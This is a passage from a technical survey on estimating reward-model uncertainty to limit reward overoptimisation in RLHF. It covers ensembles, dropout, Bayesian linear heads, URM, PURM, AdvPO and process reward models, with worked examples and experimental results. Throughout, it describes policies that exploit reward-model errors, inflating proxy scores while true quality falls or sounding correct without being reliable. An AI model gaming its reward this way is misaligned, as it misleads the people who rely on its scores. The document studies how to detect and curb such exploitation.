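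That change at the end is important because, without new labels, a bonus for uncertainty would lead the policy towards the regions where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The bonus does little harm while raters correct the reward model on the trajectories it encourages.

Cutting a trajectory short is an alternative to penalising it. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) train a model of a robot's movements by having it predict many steps ahead from its own predictions. Five output heads on a shared network predict each next state, and the variance across their predictions is the uncertainty estimate. The simulation runs for at least four steps, then stops as soon as this variance reaches a threshold set during a warm-up phase. Only the steps before that point count towards training. Because a single uncertain step can end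 the simulation, the rule is closer to taking the maximum of the step uncertainties than their sum.

On data from a four-legged robot, the method needed 924 simulated steps in total, about 72 per cent fewer than the 3,250 needed by training that always predicted 32 steps ahead. Its prediction error was also lower, at 0.288 against 0.314 over 32 steps and 0.389 against 0.429 over 160. Training with a fixed length of eight steps had a lower error than the method over 32 steps (0.274) but a higher one over 160 (0.458). When dropout replaced the five heads as the estimator, the cut-off adapted clearly only at a dropout rate of 0.8, and at lower rates most simulations ended at the four-step minimum.

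The uncertainty in these experiments is again about dynamics. The 72 per cent figure is a reduction in computation while the world model learns, and is not evidence about the exploitation of a reward model. Zymla and colleagues also trained a policy with a MOPO-style penalty, which is more relevant to exploitation. They report that the penalty narrows the gap between the policy's performance in the learned model and in a simulator, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight.

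These results do not carry over directly to learned rewards, because errors in dynamics are easier to find. Each recorded transition shows the actual next state, whereas a rater's choice gives information only about the difference in total reward between two trajectories. Accordingly, when Zhan and colleagues extend their algorithm to unknown dynamics, the bound gains a separate term that requires coverage of single steps only, while the term for the reward still requires coverage of whole trajectories. For a language model writing text, the dynamics are known exactly, so a cut-off based on uncertain dynamics would never stop an answer, however wrong the reward model's score was.

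## Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Adding up uncertainty along a trajectory requires an uncertainty estimate for each score, or several plausible reward functions to compare. When the reward is linear in known features, the comparison data provide both. A neural reward model learns its own features and may have billions of weights, so researchers rely on approximations. They measure how much several trained reward models disagree, how much one model's scores change when random parts of it are switched off, or how far an answer lies from the training data, or they train the model to output a spread as well as a score. These methods can give similar values for familiar answers and very different ones for the unfamiliar answers that a policy discovers during training.

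### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. If the $K$ members give an answer the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the ensemble's reward is their average and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

Training makes the ensemble members' predictions more similar where data are plentiful. Their predictions can differ more elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This estimate misses any error that all the members share.

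An ensemble's members have to differ from one another. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized output layer, and fine-tuned every layer on human comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they also randomly assigned each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so that each copy learned from a different half of the data.

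The undetermined zero of the reward scale also distorts the spread of an ensemble's scores. Suppose three members score two answers (1, 0), (6, 5) and (11, 10). They agree that the first answer is better by one point, yet the standard deviation for each answer is 5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators from ETH Zurich, adds a term to the training loss that pulls the average of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. Another remedy is to subtract each member's score for a reference answer from its other scores before measuring the spread.

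An ensemble of $K$ full models takes $K$ times as much compute to train and run as a single model, and $K$ times as much storage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the training compute and storage by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, for each member. Every answer still has to pass through the network once per adapter.

The version that takes the least compute uses one shared network with several small output heads. The network runs once and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, which each head turns into a score. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each, and keeps them diverse by penalising each head for moving far from its random starting point. But all the heads receive the same embedding, so if the shared network gives a strange answer the same embedding as an ordinary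 one, each head will give both answers the same score, and the heads will disagree no more about the strange answer than about the ordinary one.

### Random dropout at scoring time

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, the same answer gets a slightly different score on each pass, and the standard deviation of these scores can serve as an uncertainty estimate. The driving planner described earlier estimates its reward uncertainty this way.

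The version in *RewardUQ* works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward,

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale and $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The method places dropout just before the output layer and draws 20 random masks, each of which gives different probabilities and hence a different reward. Because the masks act so late, the bulk of the network needs to run only once per answer. Training is more expensive, since it adjusts the whole network.

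A simplified case shows what dropout responds to. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i \theta_i z_i$ of the numbers in the embedding, and dropout removes each one with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate. The standard deviation of the reward is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \theta_i^2 z_i^2}$$

This measures how large the individual contributions to the score are and does not depend directly on the number of comparisons. Doubling the data changes the estimate only if it changes the weights. A feature with a weight of zero adds nothing to the estimate, even if the weight is zero because the feature never occurred in the data. Dropout in earlier layers has more complicated effects, but the developer still chooses the dropout rate, which determines much of the estimate's size.

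### Distance from the comparison data

The last step of an ordinary reward model is linear: it multiplies the final-layer embedding $e(x,y)$ by a vector of learned weights $\phi$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this to apply the linear formula to a trained network. They summarise the embeddings of all answers in the comparison data $D$ in a matrix, and derive the uncertainty from its inverse:

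$$M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{y \in \{y_w^i,\, y_l^i\}} e(x^i,y)\,e(x^i,y)^\top, \qquad U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}\, e(x,y)}$$

Here $b$ sets the width of the confidence interval and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty is small if an answer's embedding resembles many embeddings in the data and large if it points in a direction that is rare there.

The method works with an existing reward model and does not require a second one. Once the inverse is stored, scoring an answer takes about $d^2$ multiplications for an embedding of $d$ numbers. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 17 million, which is negligible compared with a pass through a network with seven billion weights.

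Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $U$ plus a constant bounds the error in the reward. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and a regularity condition on how training changes its outputs. The constant allows for errors in the embedding itself. They leave it out when comparing answers because it is the same for every answer, so $U$ does not measure where the embedding is poor.

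$M_D$ also differs from the matrix that Zhu and colleagues use, which adds up the differences between the two answers in each comparison. Suppose that raters make 1,000 comparisons of their two example answers, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and that $\lambda = b = 1$. The first feature is the same in both answers, so it cancels in the difference matrix and has an uncertainty of 1, as it would without any data. $M_D$ gives it an uncertainty of 0.03, because the feature appeared in 2,000 answers. $M_D$ will therefore make a policy look safer than it is if the policy changes such a feature, for instance by writing longer answers when both answers in every comparison had the same length.

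The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* does use differences. It starts from a bell-shaped distribution over the model's weights, narrows it using the data, and reports the standard deviation of the resulting reward. The exact calculation also counts close comparisons more heavily. A comparison with a predicted reward gap of 4 carries about a fourteenth as much information as one with a gap of 0. *RewardUQ* skips this weighting to save computation, so it overstates how much can be learned from one-sided comparisons. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* takes a related approach and aims to signal more uncertainty further from the training data.

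#### AdvPO: the check against error

Zhang and colleagues needed a known true reward to test whether $U$ rises when the reward is wrong. They used "gold" reward models with 13 billion parameters as stand-ins for human judges, and trained 7-billion-parameter proxies on their labels. One experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations, which raters judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other used TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They deliberately mislabelled 30 per cent of the comparisons. The proxies were 69 per cent accurate on HH and 76 per cent accurate on TL;DR.

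They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO for 1,500 steps, setting the KL penalty to zero to provoke severe overoptimisation. Every ten steps they saved the policy's answers and computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and the uncertainty. On both datasets the uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, similar in total size to the single proxy, tracked the gap less well, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily with the gap. Increasing the ensemble to five models did not help.

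The saved answers come from all stages of training, and both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow as training goes on. Part of the relationship between them may come from this shared trend. A stricter check would compare answers from the same stage to see whether the more uncertain ones are also more overrated.

#### AdvPO: the effect on training

AdvPO, short for adversarial policy optimisation, trains the policy against the worst plausible weights $\phi$. It measures the policy's advantage over a set of reference answers, such as the ones that raters preferred. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the quantity it maximises is

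$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[e(x,y_{\text{ref}})]$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the fitted weight vector. This has the same form as the pessimistic formula of Zhu and colleagues, with learned embeddings in place of fixed features. The penalty depends on how far the policy's *average* embedding has moved from the reference answers, so it follows the training path.

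AdvPO averages over answers before applying a penalty, which makes it less cautious than a method that penalises each answer. Suppose half of a policy's answers have embeddings that differ from the reference by +1 in some uncertain direction, and the other half differ by −1. A penalty on each answer would apply to both halves. But any weight that makes the first half worse than estimated makes the second half better by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is not uncertain and AdvPO applies no penalty.

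Under PPO, the proxy reward kept rising while the reward assigned by the gold models eventually fell. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the uncertainty stable, and its policy stayed closer to the starting policy.

Zhang and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote.

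| AdvPO compared with | HH: win / tie / loss (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each answer | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
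| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison. On TL;DR, however, its lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also receives the reference answers, so much of the improvement there seems to come from those answers rather than the uncertainty estimate. The 16-point lead has a standard error of roughly 9.6 points, and the corresponding 10.5-point lead on HH has a standard error of roughly 5.4, so both are less than two standard errors from zero.

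The researchers also chose checkpoints differently for the two methods. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, while for AdvPO they looked for a high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. This may be a sensible use of the uncertainty estimate, but the table therefore does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Reward models that output a distribution

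A reward model can also output two numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and so describe a range of possible rewards. This adds almost no computation, since one pass through one network gives both. The meaning of $s$ depends on how the model learns it.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, URM, trained on numerical ratings of qualities like helpfulness and coherence. Unlike comparisons, ratings fix the level of the reward scale. URM predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each quality, combines the means into one reward, and adds up the variances to get its uncertainty.

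They tried two training losses. The first makes the observed ratings as probable as possible, so the best $s$ matches the actual spread of ratings for similar answers. The second draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating $R$. Averaged over the draws, this second loss is

$$(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$$

which always favours a smaller $s$, however much the raters disagree. The second loss gave better rankings, with 92.9 per cent accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench against 91.7 for the first. The first gave better uncertainty estimates, so Lou and colleagues used it for their experiments on uncertainty. A developer who selected reward models by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the less useful spread.

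The spread describes disagreement in the ratings, which is aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues built an ensemble of three URMs, called URME, and took the largest difference between its members' scores. They used arithmetic questions to imitate out-of-distribution inputs, reasoning that language models are bad at arithmetic. Both URM's variance and URME's disagreement were higher on these questions. On 2,000 held-out prompts, discarding answers with high uncertainty raised the accuracy of both. This is a direct check against human preferences, but the answers came from an existing dataset, not from a policy trained against the reward model.

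In training with PPO, the researchers penalised answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without a threshold, the trained policy beat the starting policy in 60.2 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. It did better with each of the three thresholds they tried, and best with the loosest. In another experiment, they repeatedly had the policy generate answers, ranked them with URM, and trained the policy on the rankings with DPO. Using all the rankings made the policy degenerate, but using only the less uncertain half produced a better policy than training with the reward model recommended for that starting policy.

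#### PURM: learning a spread from comparisons

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, extend the idea to ordinary comparisons. Their model, PURM, gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards and averages the Bradley-Terry formula over the possible gaps:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int \sigma(z)\;\mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ s_1^2+s_2^2\big)\,dz$$

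Shrinking the spread makes the rater's choice more probable when the means rank a pair correctly, and widening it does so when they rank the pair wrongly. PURM therefore learns larger spreads for the kinds of training pairs it gets wrong.

A single pair isn't enough to separate the mean from the spread. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer, their choices fit both a reward gap of 0.41 with no spread and a gap of about 0.65 with a standard deviation of 2. Only patterns that the network finds across many pairs can favour one explanation over the other. Nothing in the loss makes the spread grow where there are no data. *RewardUQ* classes both URM and PURM as estimators of aleatoric uncertainty, and compares only ensemble and Bayesian methods.

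PURM doesn't use $s$ itself as the uncertainty. It computes how much the answer's reward distribution overlaps with that of another answer,

$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

and averages this over many other answers. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for well-separated ones. During policy training, the other answers are up to a million of the policy's most recent ones.

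One property of the measure matters for exploitation. Suppose all the other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean of the new answer | Standard deviation | Uncertainty (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.43 |

An answer with an unusually high score counts as *less* uncertain simply because its score is far from the rest. Sun and colleagues subtract ten times the uncertainty from the reward, which puts an ordinary answer at −10 and the answer with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 at 2.6. The penalty widens the gap between them from 4 points to 12.6. An answer with a mean of −4 also ends up above the ordinary ones, at −5.4. Real scores are more spread out, which weakens the effect, but a confidently overrated answer can still avoid most of the penalty.

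#### PURM: the experiments

Sun and colleagues trained PURM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public preference datasets. It ranked 84.2 per cent of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 82.9 for a standard reward model and 84.8 for the average of five standard models.

Two experiments tested PURM's uncertainty estimate. The first reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's average uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed, then fell. This is the expected result, because labels that are almost all reversed are consistent with one another. Neither the five-model ensemble nor BRME, a reward model with several heads, showed this pattern. The second experiment compared ordinary chat with two sets of mathematical questions, one set of legal questions, one set in Chinese, and one in Japanese. PURM was more uncertain on all the unfamiliar sets than on ordinary chat,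 while the ensemble and BRME each gave similar values on all the data.

Neither test measures whether PURM is more uncertain about the particular answers it scores wrongly. The second test's result also has another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues computed the overlap between answers within each dataset, and this overlap rises whenever a reward model gives all the answers similar scores. A set of uniformly good mathematical solutions would look uncertain for that reason alone.

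The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO on prompts from HH. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Before training, the policy won 14.6 per cent of these comparisons. The table gives the number of training steps after which each win rate began to fall.

| Reward model | Steps to peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 640 | 49.1% |
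| RRM (additional training data, no uncertainty) | 576 | 49.2% |
| BRME (several heads) | 832 | 40.7% |
| Five models, average score | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, average minus variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM reached the highest peak win rate, and it peaked latest. All the step counts are multiples of 64, which suggests that the researchers evaluated the policies at that interval. If so, PURM peaked only one interval later than the ensembles, and its higher win rate is stronger evidence in its favor than its later peak. A late peak isn't valuable in itself, since BRME peaked almost 200 steps after the standard model but at a much lower win rate.

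The overlap penalty seems to have caused the improvement in this setting. With a weight of zero, PURM performed about as well as the standard model, and with a weight of 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Using $s$ as the uncertainty worked less well than using the overlap. Given the arithmetic above, though, the penalty may have helped partly by stretching the reward scale and not only by marking unreliable scores. Sun and colleagues also tried several penalty weights for PURM but took the weight for the ensemble's variance penalty from earlier work.

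### The same data, different extrapolations

An example with two features shows why estimators that agree on familiar answers can disagree on others. Suppose the first feature measures how directly an answer addresses the question, and the data put its weight at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second measures flattery, which never occurs in the data, so the data don't constrain its weight. Fitting the model with the usual penalty on large weights sets this weight to 0. The table shows the output of different estimators for three answers, with each answer's features listed in that order.

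| Estimator | Ordinary answer (1, 0) | Very direct answer (5, 0) | Flattering answer (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Ensemble, flattery weights start at random values | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Ensemble, flattery weights all start at 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dropout at a rate of 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Output distribution with learned spread | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

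The example assumes that the unknown flattery weight, before any data, and the random starting values both have a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes that label noise gives the output distribution a spread of 0.1.

All five methods' estimates agree for the ordinary answer, so a test on data like the training set could not distinguish them. For the flattering answer, the estimates differ by a factor of 50. The data cannot show which estimate is right, so each method relies on its own assumption. In the ensembles, this assumption is in the starting weights, because training never changes a weight for a feature that is always zero. This is why *RewardUQ* tries to keep its heads close to different random starting points.

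Even the Bayesian head gives an uncertainty of 5.0 only because the embedding represents flattery separately. If the network had learned to ignore flattery, the flattering answer would have an embedding of (1, 0) and an uncertainty of 0.1.

Real reward models show a similar divergence. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs, and that these differences carry over to the policies trained against them. The random seed used in pretraining strongly influenced the results. An ensemble fine-tuned from a single pretrained model doesn't capture that source of variation.

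### How well the estimates predict error

Gleave and Irving raised this concern in 2022, after a negative result. They hoped to use ensembles for active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which comparisons people label. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels.

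They compared random choice with three selection rules: choosing the comparison closest to 50-50, the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, or the one to which a randomly chosen member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, none of the rules did significantly better than random choice. The first rule may fail because people often disagree on comparisons close to 50-50, which makes the labels noisy. The second rule's failure was more surprising, since disagreement is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty. An earlier study had found that a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the video games and simulated robot tasks tested.

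Active learning can fail even when the uncertainty estimate is good, because all the comparisons may be about equally informative. To test the estimate directly, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the truth. The rank correlation between this error and the disagreement among ensemble members was at most 0.36. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that the more uncertain of two random comparisons has the larger error about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

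The correlation increased modestly with more members and with larger models. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated. When it gave an answer a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, raters preferred it roughly 70 per cent of the time. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated overall even if its uncertainty estimates don't identify which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because all started from one pretrained model. They saw a trade-off between the benefits of a good shared starting point and the diversity that an ensemble needs.

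*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, covers far larger models and several estimators: ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. It uses Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It also uses versions with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The training data come from three datasets, and the final test is RewardBench.

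Its main metric starts from an interval around each reward, $r \pm \beta u$. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Let $W$ be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $CT$ the share that are confident and correct, and $CF$ the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{W + \alpha(1-W)} - \frac{CF}{(1-W) + \alpha W}$$

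with $\alpha = 0.2$ in the experiments. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 60 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong about 5. Its score is $0.60/0.84 - 0.05/0.36 \approx 0.58$. A model with the same accuracy that is always confident scores 0.40, so useful uncertainty estimates improve the result. But an always-confident model with 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.62. The metric therefore combines the quality of the uncertainty estimate with plain accuracy, and a higher score does not necessarily mean a better estimate. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that any single score involves such trade-offs.

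The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods that leave the main network unchanged, such as the Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, did much better with a model already tuned for reward prediction. With a general-purpose model, these methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

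This result is compatible with Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a common starting point harms the estimate. A well-tuned starting model improves accuracy and gives the heads better features, both of which raise the ranking score. It may also make the members more alike, which would weaken the link between disagreement and error without necessarily lowering the score. *RewardUQ* shows that the estimates can separate many correct predictions from wrong ones on a benchmark, but the ranking score does not replace the rank correlation that Gleave and Irving measured.

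*RewardUQ* also leaves out policy training to study the estimates without the complications that training adds. Its test answers come from a fixed benchmark, so no policy has been trained against the reward models being tested. Such training selects for answers with large positive reward errors, and also for low reported uncertainty if the reward penalizes uncertainty. The AdvPO, URM and PURM experiments include policy training, but each uses its own models, data and judges, so they can't establish which estimator works best during policy training.

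## Uncertainty along a chain of reasoning steps

A policy that solves a problem in many steps can go wrong at any of them. A reward model that scores only the finished answer gives one score and one uncertainty value for the whole text. A high uncertainty value suggests that something in the solution is unfamiliar, but does not show which step it came from. A process reward model scores each step, so developers can follow both the score and its uncertainty along the trajectory.

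### What a step's score measures

Labelling every step by hand is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) uses an automatic method, based on the idea that a good step is one that can lead to the correct answer. A language model called the completer continues the solution $N$ times from step $t$. If $K_t$ of the continuations reach the known answer, the label for the step is

$$\hat q_t = \frac{K_t}{N}$$

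Developers train the process reward model to predict this label from the problem and the steps up to $t$. Once trained, the model needs neither the known answer nor any continuations.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes a "hard" label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 16 continuations succeed, the first kind of label is 0.19 and the hard label is 1. Sampling from every step takes a lot of computation, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to find the first error. If no continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half. For a solution with 32 steps, the search samples from about five positions.

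A model trained on these labels predicts the completer's chance of success, which *SCAN* (2025) distinguishes from the correctness of the step. A strong completer may correct an arithmetic slip, which gives the wrong step a high label, while a weak completer may fail after a correct step and give it a low one. *SPARE* (2025) found that labels from sampled continuations were right for about 87 per cent of steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 76 per cent on the harder MATH dataset.

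Scoring each step also gives a policy more to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the reward model favours plausible steps over valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### A range for each step's chance of success

The labels are noisy even if the completer is the right one. If it succeeds half the time, the share of successes among 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.125, so two rounds of sampling could easily give 6 and 10 successes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM on the counts themselves. For each step it predicts a mean chance of success $\mu_t$ and a concentration $\kappa_t$, which together describe a beta distribution over the true chance. The standard deviation of that distribution is

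$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{\kappa_t+1}}$$

With a mean of 0.8, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.18, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.04. Training maximizes the probability of the observed counts, with an extra penalty for high concentration when the mean is far from the observed share.

The likelihood already allows for chance variation among 16 continuations, so this variation alone is no reason to lower the concentration. A low concentration means that solutions that the network represents similarly have different chances of success. Like the learned spreads in PURM and URM, the concentration has no built-in tendency to indicate more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

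In best-of-16 selection on four visual reasoning benchmarks, BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying network. Li and colleagues then used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling and which partial solutions to continue. This method used 17 to 34 per cent fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, with slightly higher accuracy. Replacing the learned uncertainty with $\sqrt{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}$, which depends only on the score, worked less well. However, that comparison also replaced BetaPRM with a standard reward model, so it does not isolate the value of the uncertainty estimate.

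### Error from a change of policy

Developers often use a process reward model with a different policy from the completer that produced its labels. Let $\pi_1$ be the completer and $\pi_2$ the policy in use, and let $q_t^{\pi}$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ reaches the correct answer from step $t$. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of the predicted reward $r_t$ into two parts:

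$$r_t - q_t^{\pi_2} = \underbrace{\big(r_t - q_t^{\pi_1}\big)}_{\text{reward-model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\big(q_t^{\pi_1} - q_t^{\pi_2}\big)}_{\text{policy uncertainty}}$$

Suppose the completer succeeds from some step 90 per cent of the time, the policy in use succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicts 0.85. The prediction is 0.35 too high for the policy in use, which is the 0.40 gap between the two policies minus the 0.05 by which the reward model underestimates the completer.

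More labels from the completer could remove the first part but not the second. An ensemble trained on those labels would also miss the second part, because every member would learn to predict about 0.9. The second part is a bias, although Qiao and colleagues call it "policy uncertainty". Scores are too high if the policy in use is weaker than the completer, and too low if it is stronger.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses the predicted chance of success to choose how many answers to sample, so an overestimate leads to too few samples. If each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, seven answers give a 99 per cent chance that at least one is correct. If the true chance is 10 per cent, seven answers give only a 52 per cent chance, and reaching 99 per cent takes 44. The method therefore collects new labels from the policy in use and trains the reward model to predict a low quantile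 of the chance of success. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also calibrates the scores against observed outcomes, using optimal transport to map one distribution onto the other.

Qiao and colleagues tested the two parts of the error on visual reasoning problems. To test the first part, they trained a process reward model based on InternVL3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, without the Geometry3K dataset. On held-out problems from a familiar dataset, MathV360K, the errors varied but were centred on zero. The errors were substantially larger on Geometry3K. The test labels came from the same source as the training labels, so a change of policy cannot explain the difference.

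For the second part, they sampled 16 continuations per partial solution from a weaker policy, a model with 2 billion parameters. The reward model overestimated this policy's chances of solving familiar problems from UniGeo, and overestimated them more for unfamiliar problems from MathVision. They show all four sets of errors as histograms, without summary statistics. The UniGeo result is clearer evidence of policy error, because on MathVision both the problems and the policy are new to the reward model.

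### Updating a belief at each step

Qiao and colleagues propose BayesianPRM, a model designed to reduce both parts of the error. It has 20 output heads on a shared network, and a fixed random component in each head keeps their predictions different. The final score is a weighted average of these predictions, with weights that represent a belief about which heads to trust. BayesianPRM recomputes the weights at every step from the solution so far, without carrying forward the previous step's belief.

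Two updates produce the weights. The first favours heads that predict the counts well. If all the heads start with equal weight, the ideal new weight of head $m$ is

$$\alpha_m^{\text{rel}} \propto \Big[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\Big]^{1/\beta_1}$$

With $\beta_1 = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. Qiao and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.05, which has the same effect as counting every continuation 20 times. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, a head that predicts 0.75 gets about 1.1 times the weight of one that predicts 0.70 under Bayes' rule, and about 7 times the weight under their setting. New solutions have no continuation counts, so a small network is trained to predict the weights, using the 20 per cent of the data held out from training the heads.

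The second update moves weight towards lower predictions:

$$\alpha_m \propto \alpha_m^{\text{rel}}\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2}$$

Here $\beta_2$ is also 0.05. Suppose three heads have equal weight after the first update. If they predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the final score is 0.50, almost equal to the lowest prediction. If they predict 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, the final score is 0.875, slightly below their average of 0.88.

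This second update is meant to correct for the change of policy, but its effect depends on how much the heads disagree. If the policy in use succeeds only half the time and all three heads predict about 0.9 because the completer was stronger, the final score cannot fall below 0.86. The update can also only lower scores, so it increases the error when the policy in use is stronger than the completer. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is most effective when overestimates dominate.

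The main tests used InternVL3-8B as the policy on four benchmarks: MathVision, MathVista, MMStar and the image-only part of MathVerse. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted and observed chance of success, so lower is better.

| Reward model | Brier score | Part due to overestimates | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | 0.209 | 0.195 | 55.0% |
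| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.215 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.148 | 56.5% |

BayesianPRM's predictions are better than the standard model's but still far from accurate. Its Brier score of 0.173 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for the standard model. Overestimates account for 93 per cent of the standard model's squared error and 85 per cent of BayesianPRM's. In a separate experiment, the labels for the weighting network came from InternVL3-8B itself, and the Brier score fell to 0.123. New labels from the policy in use therefore removed a good deal of the error that the conservative update had left.

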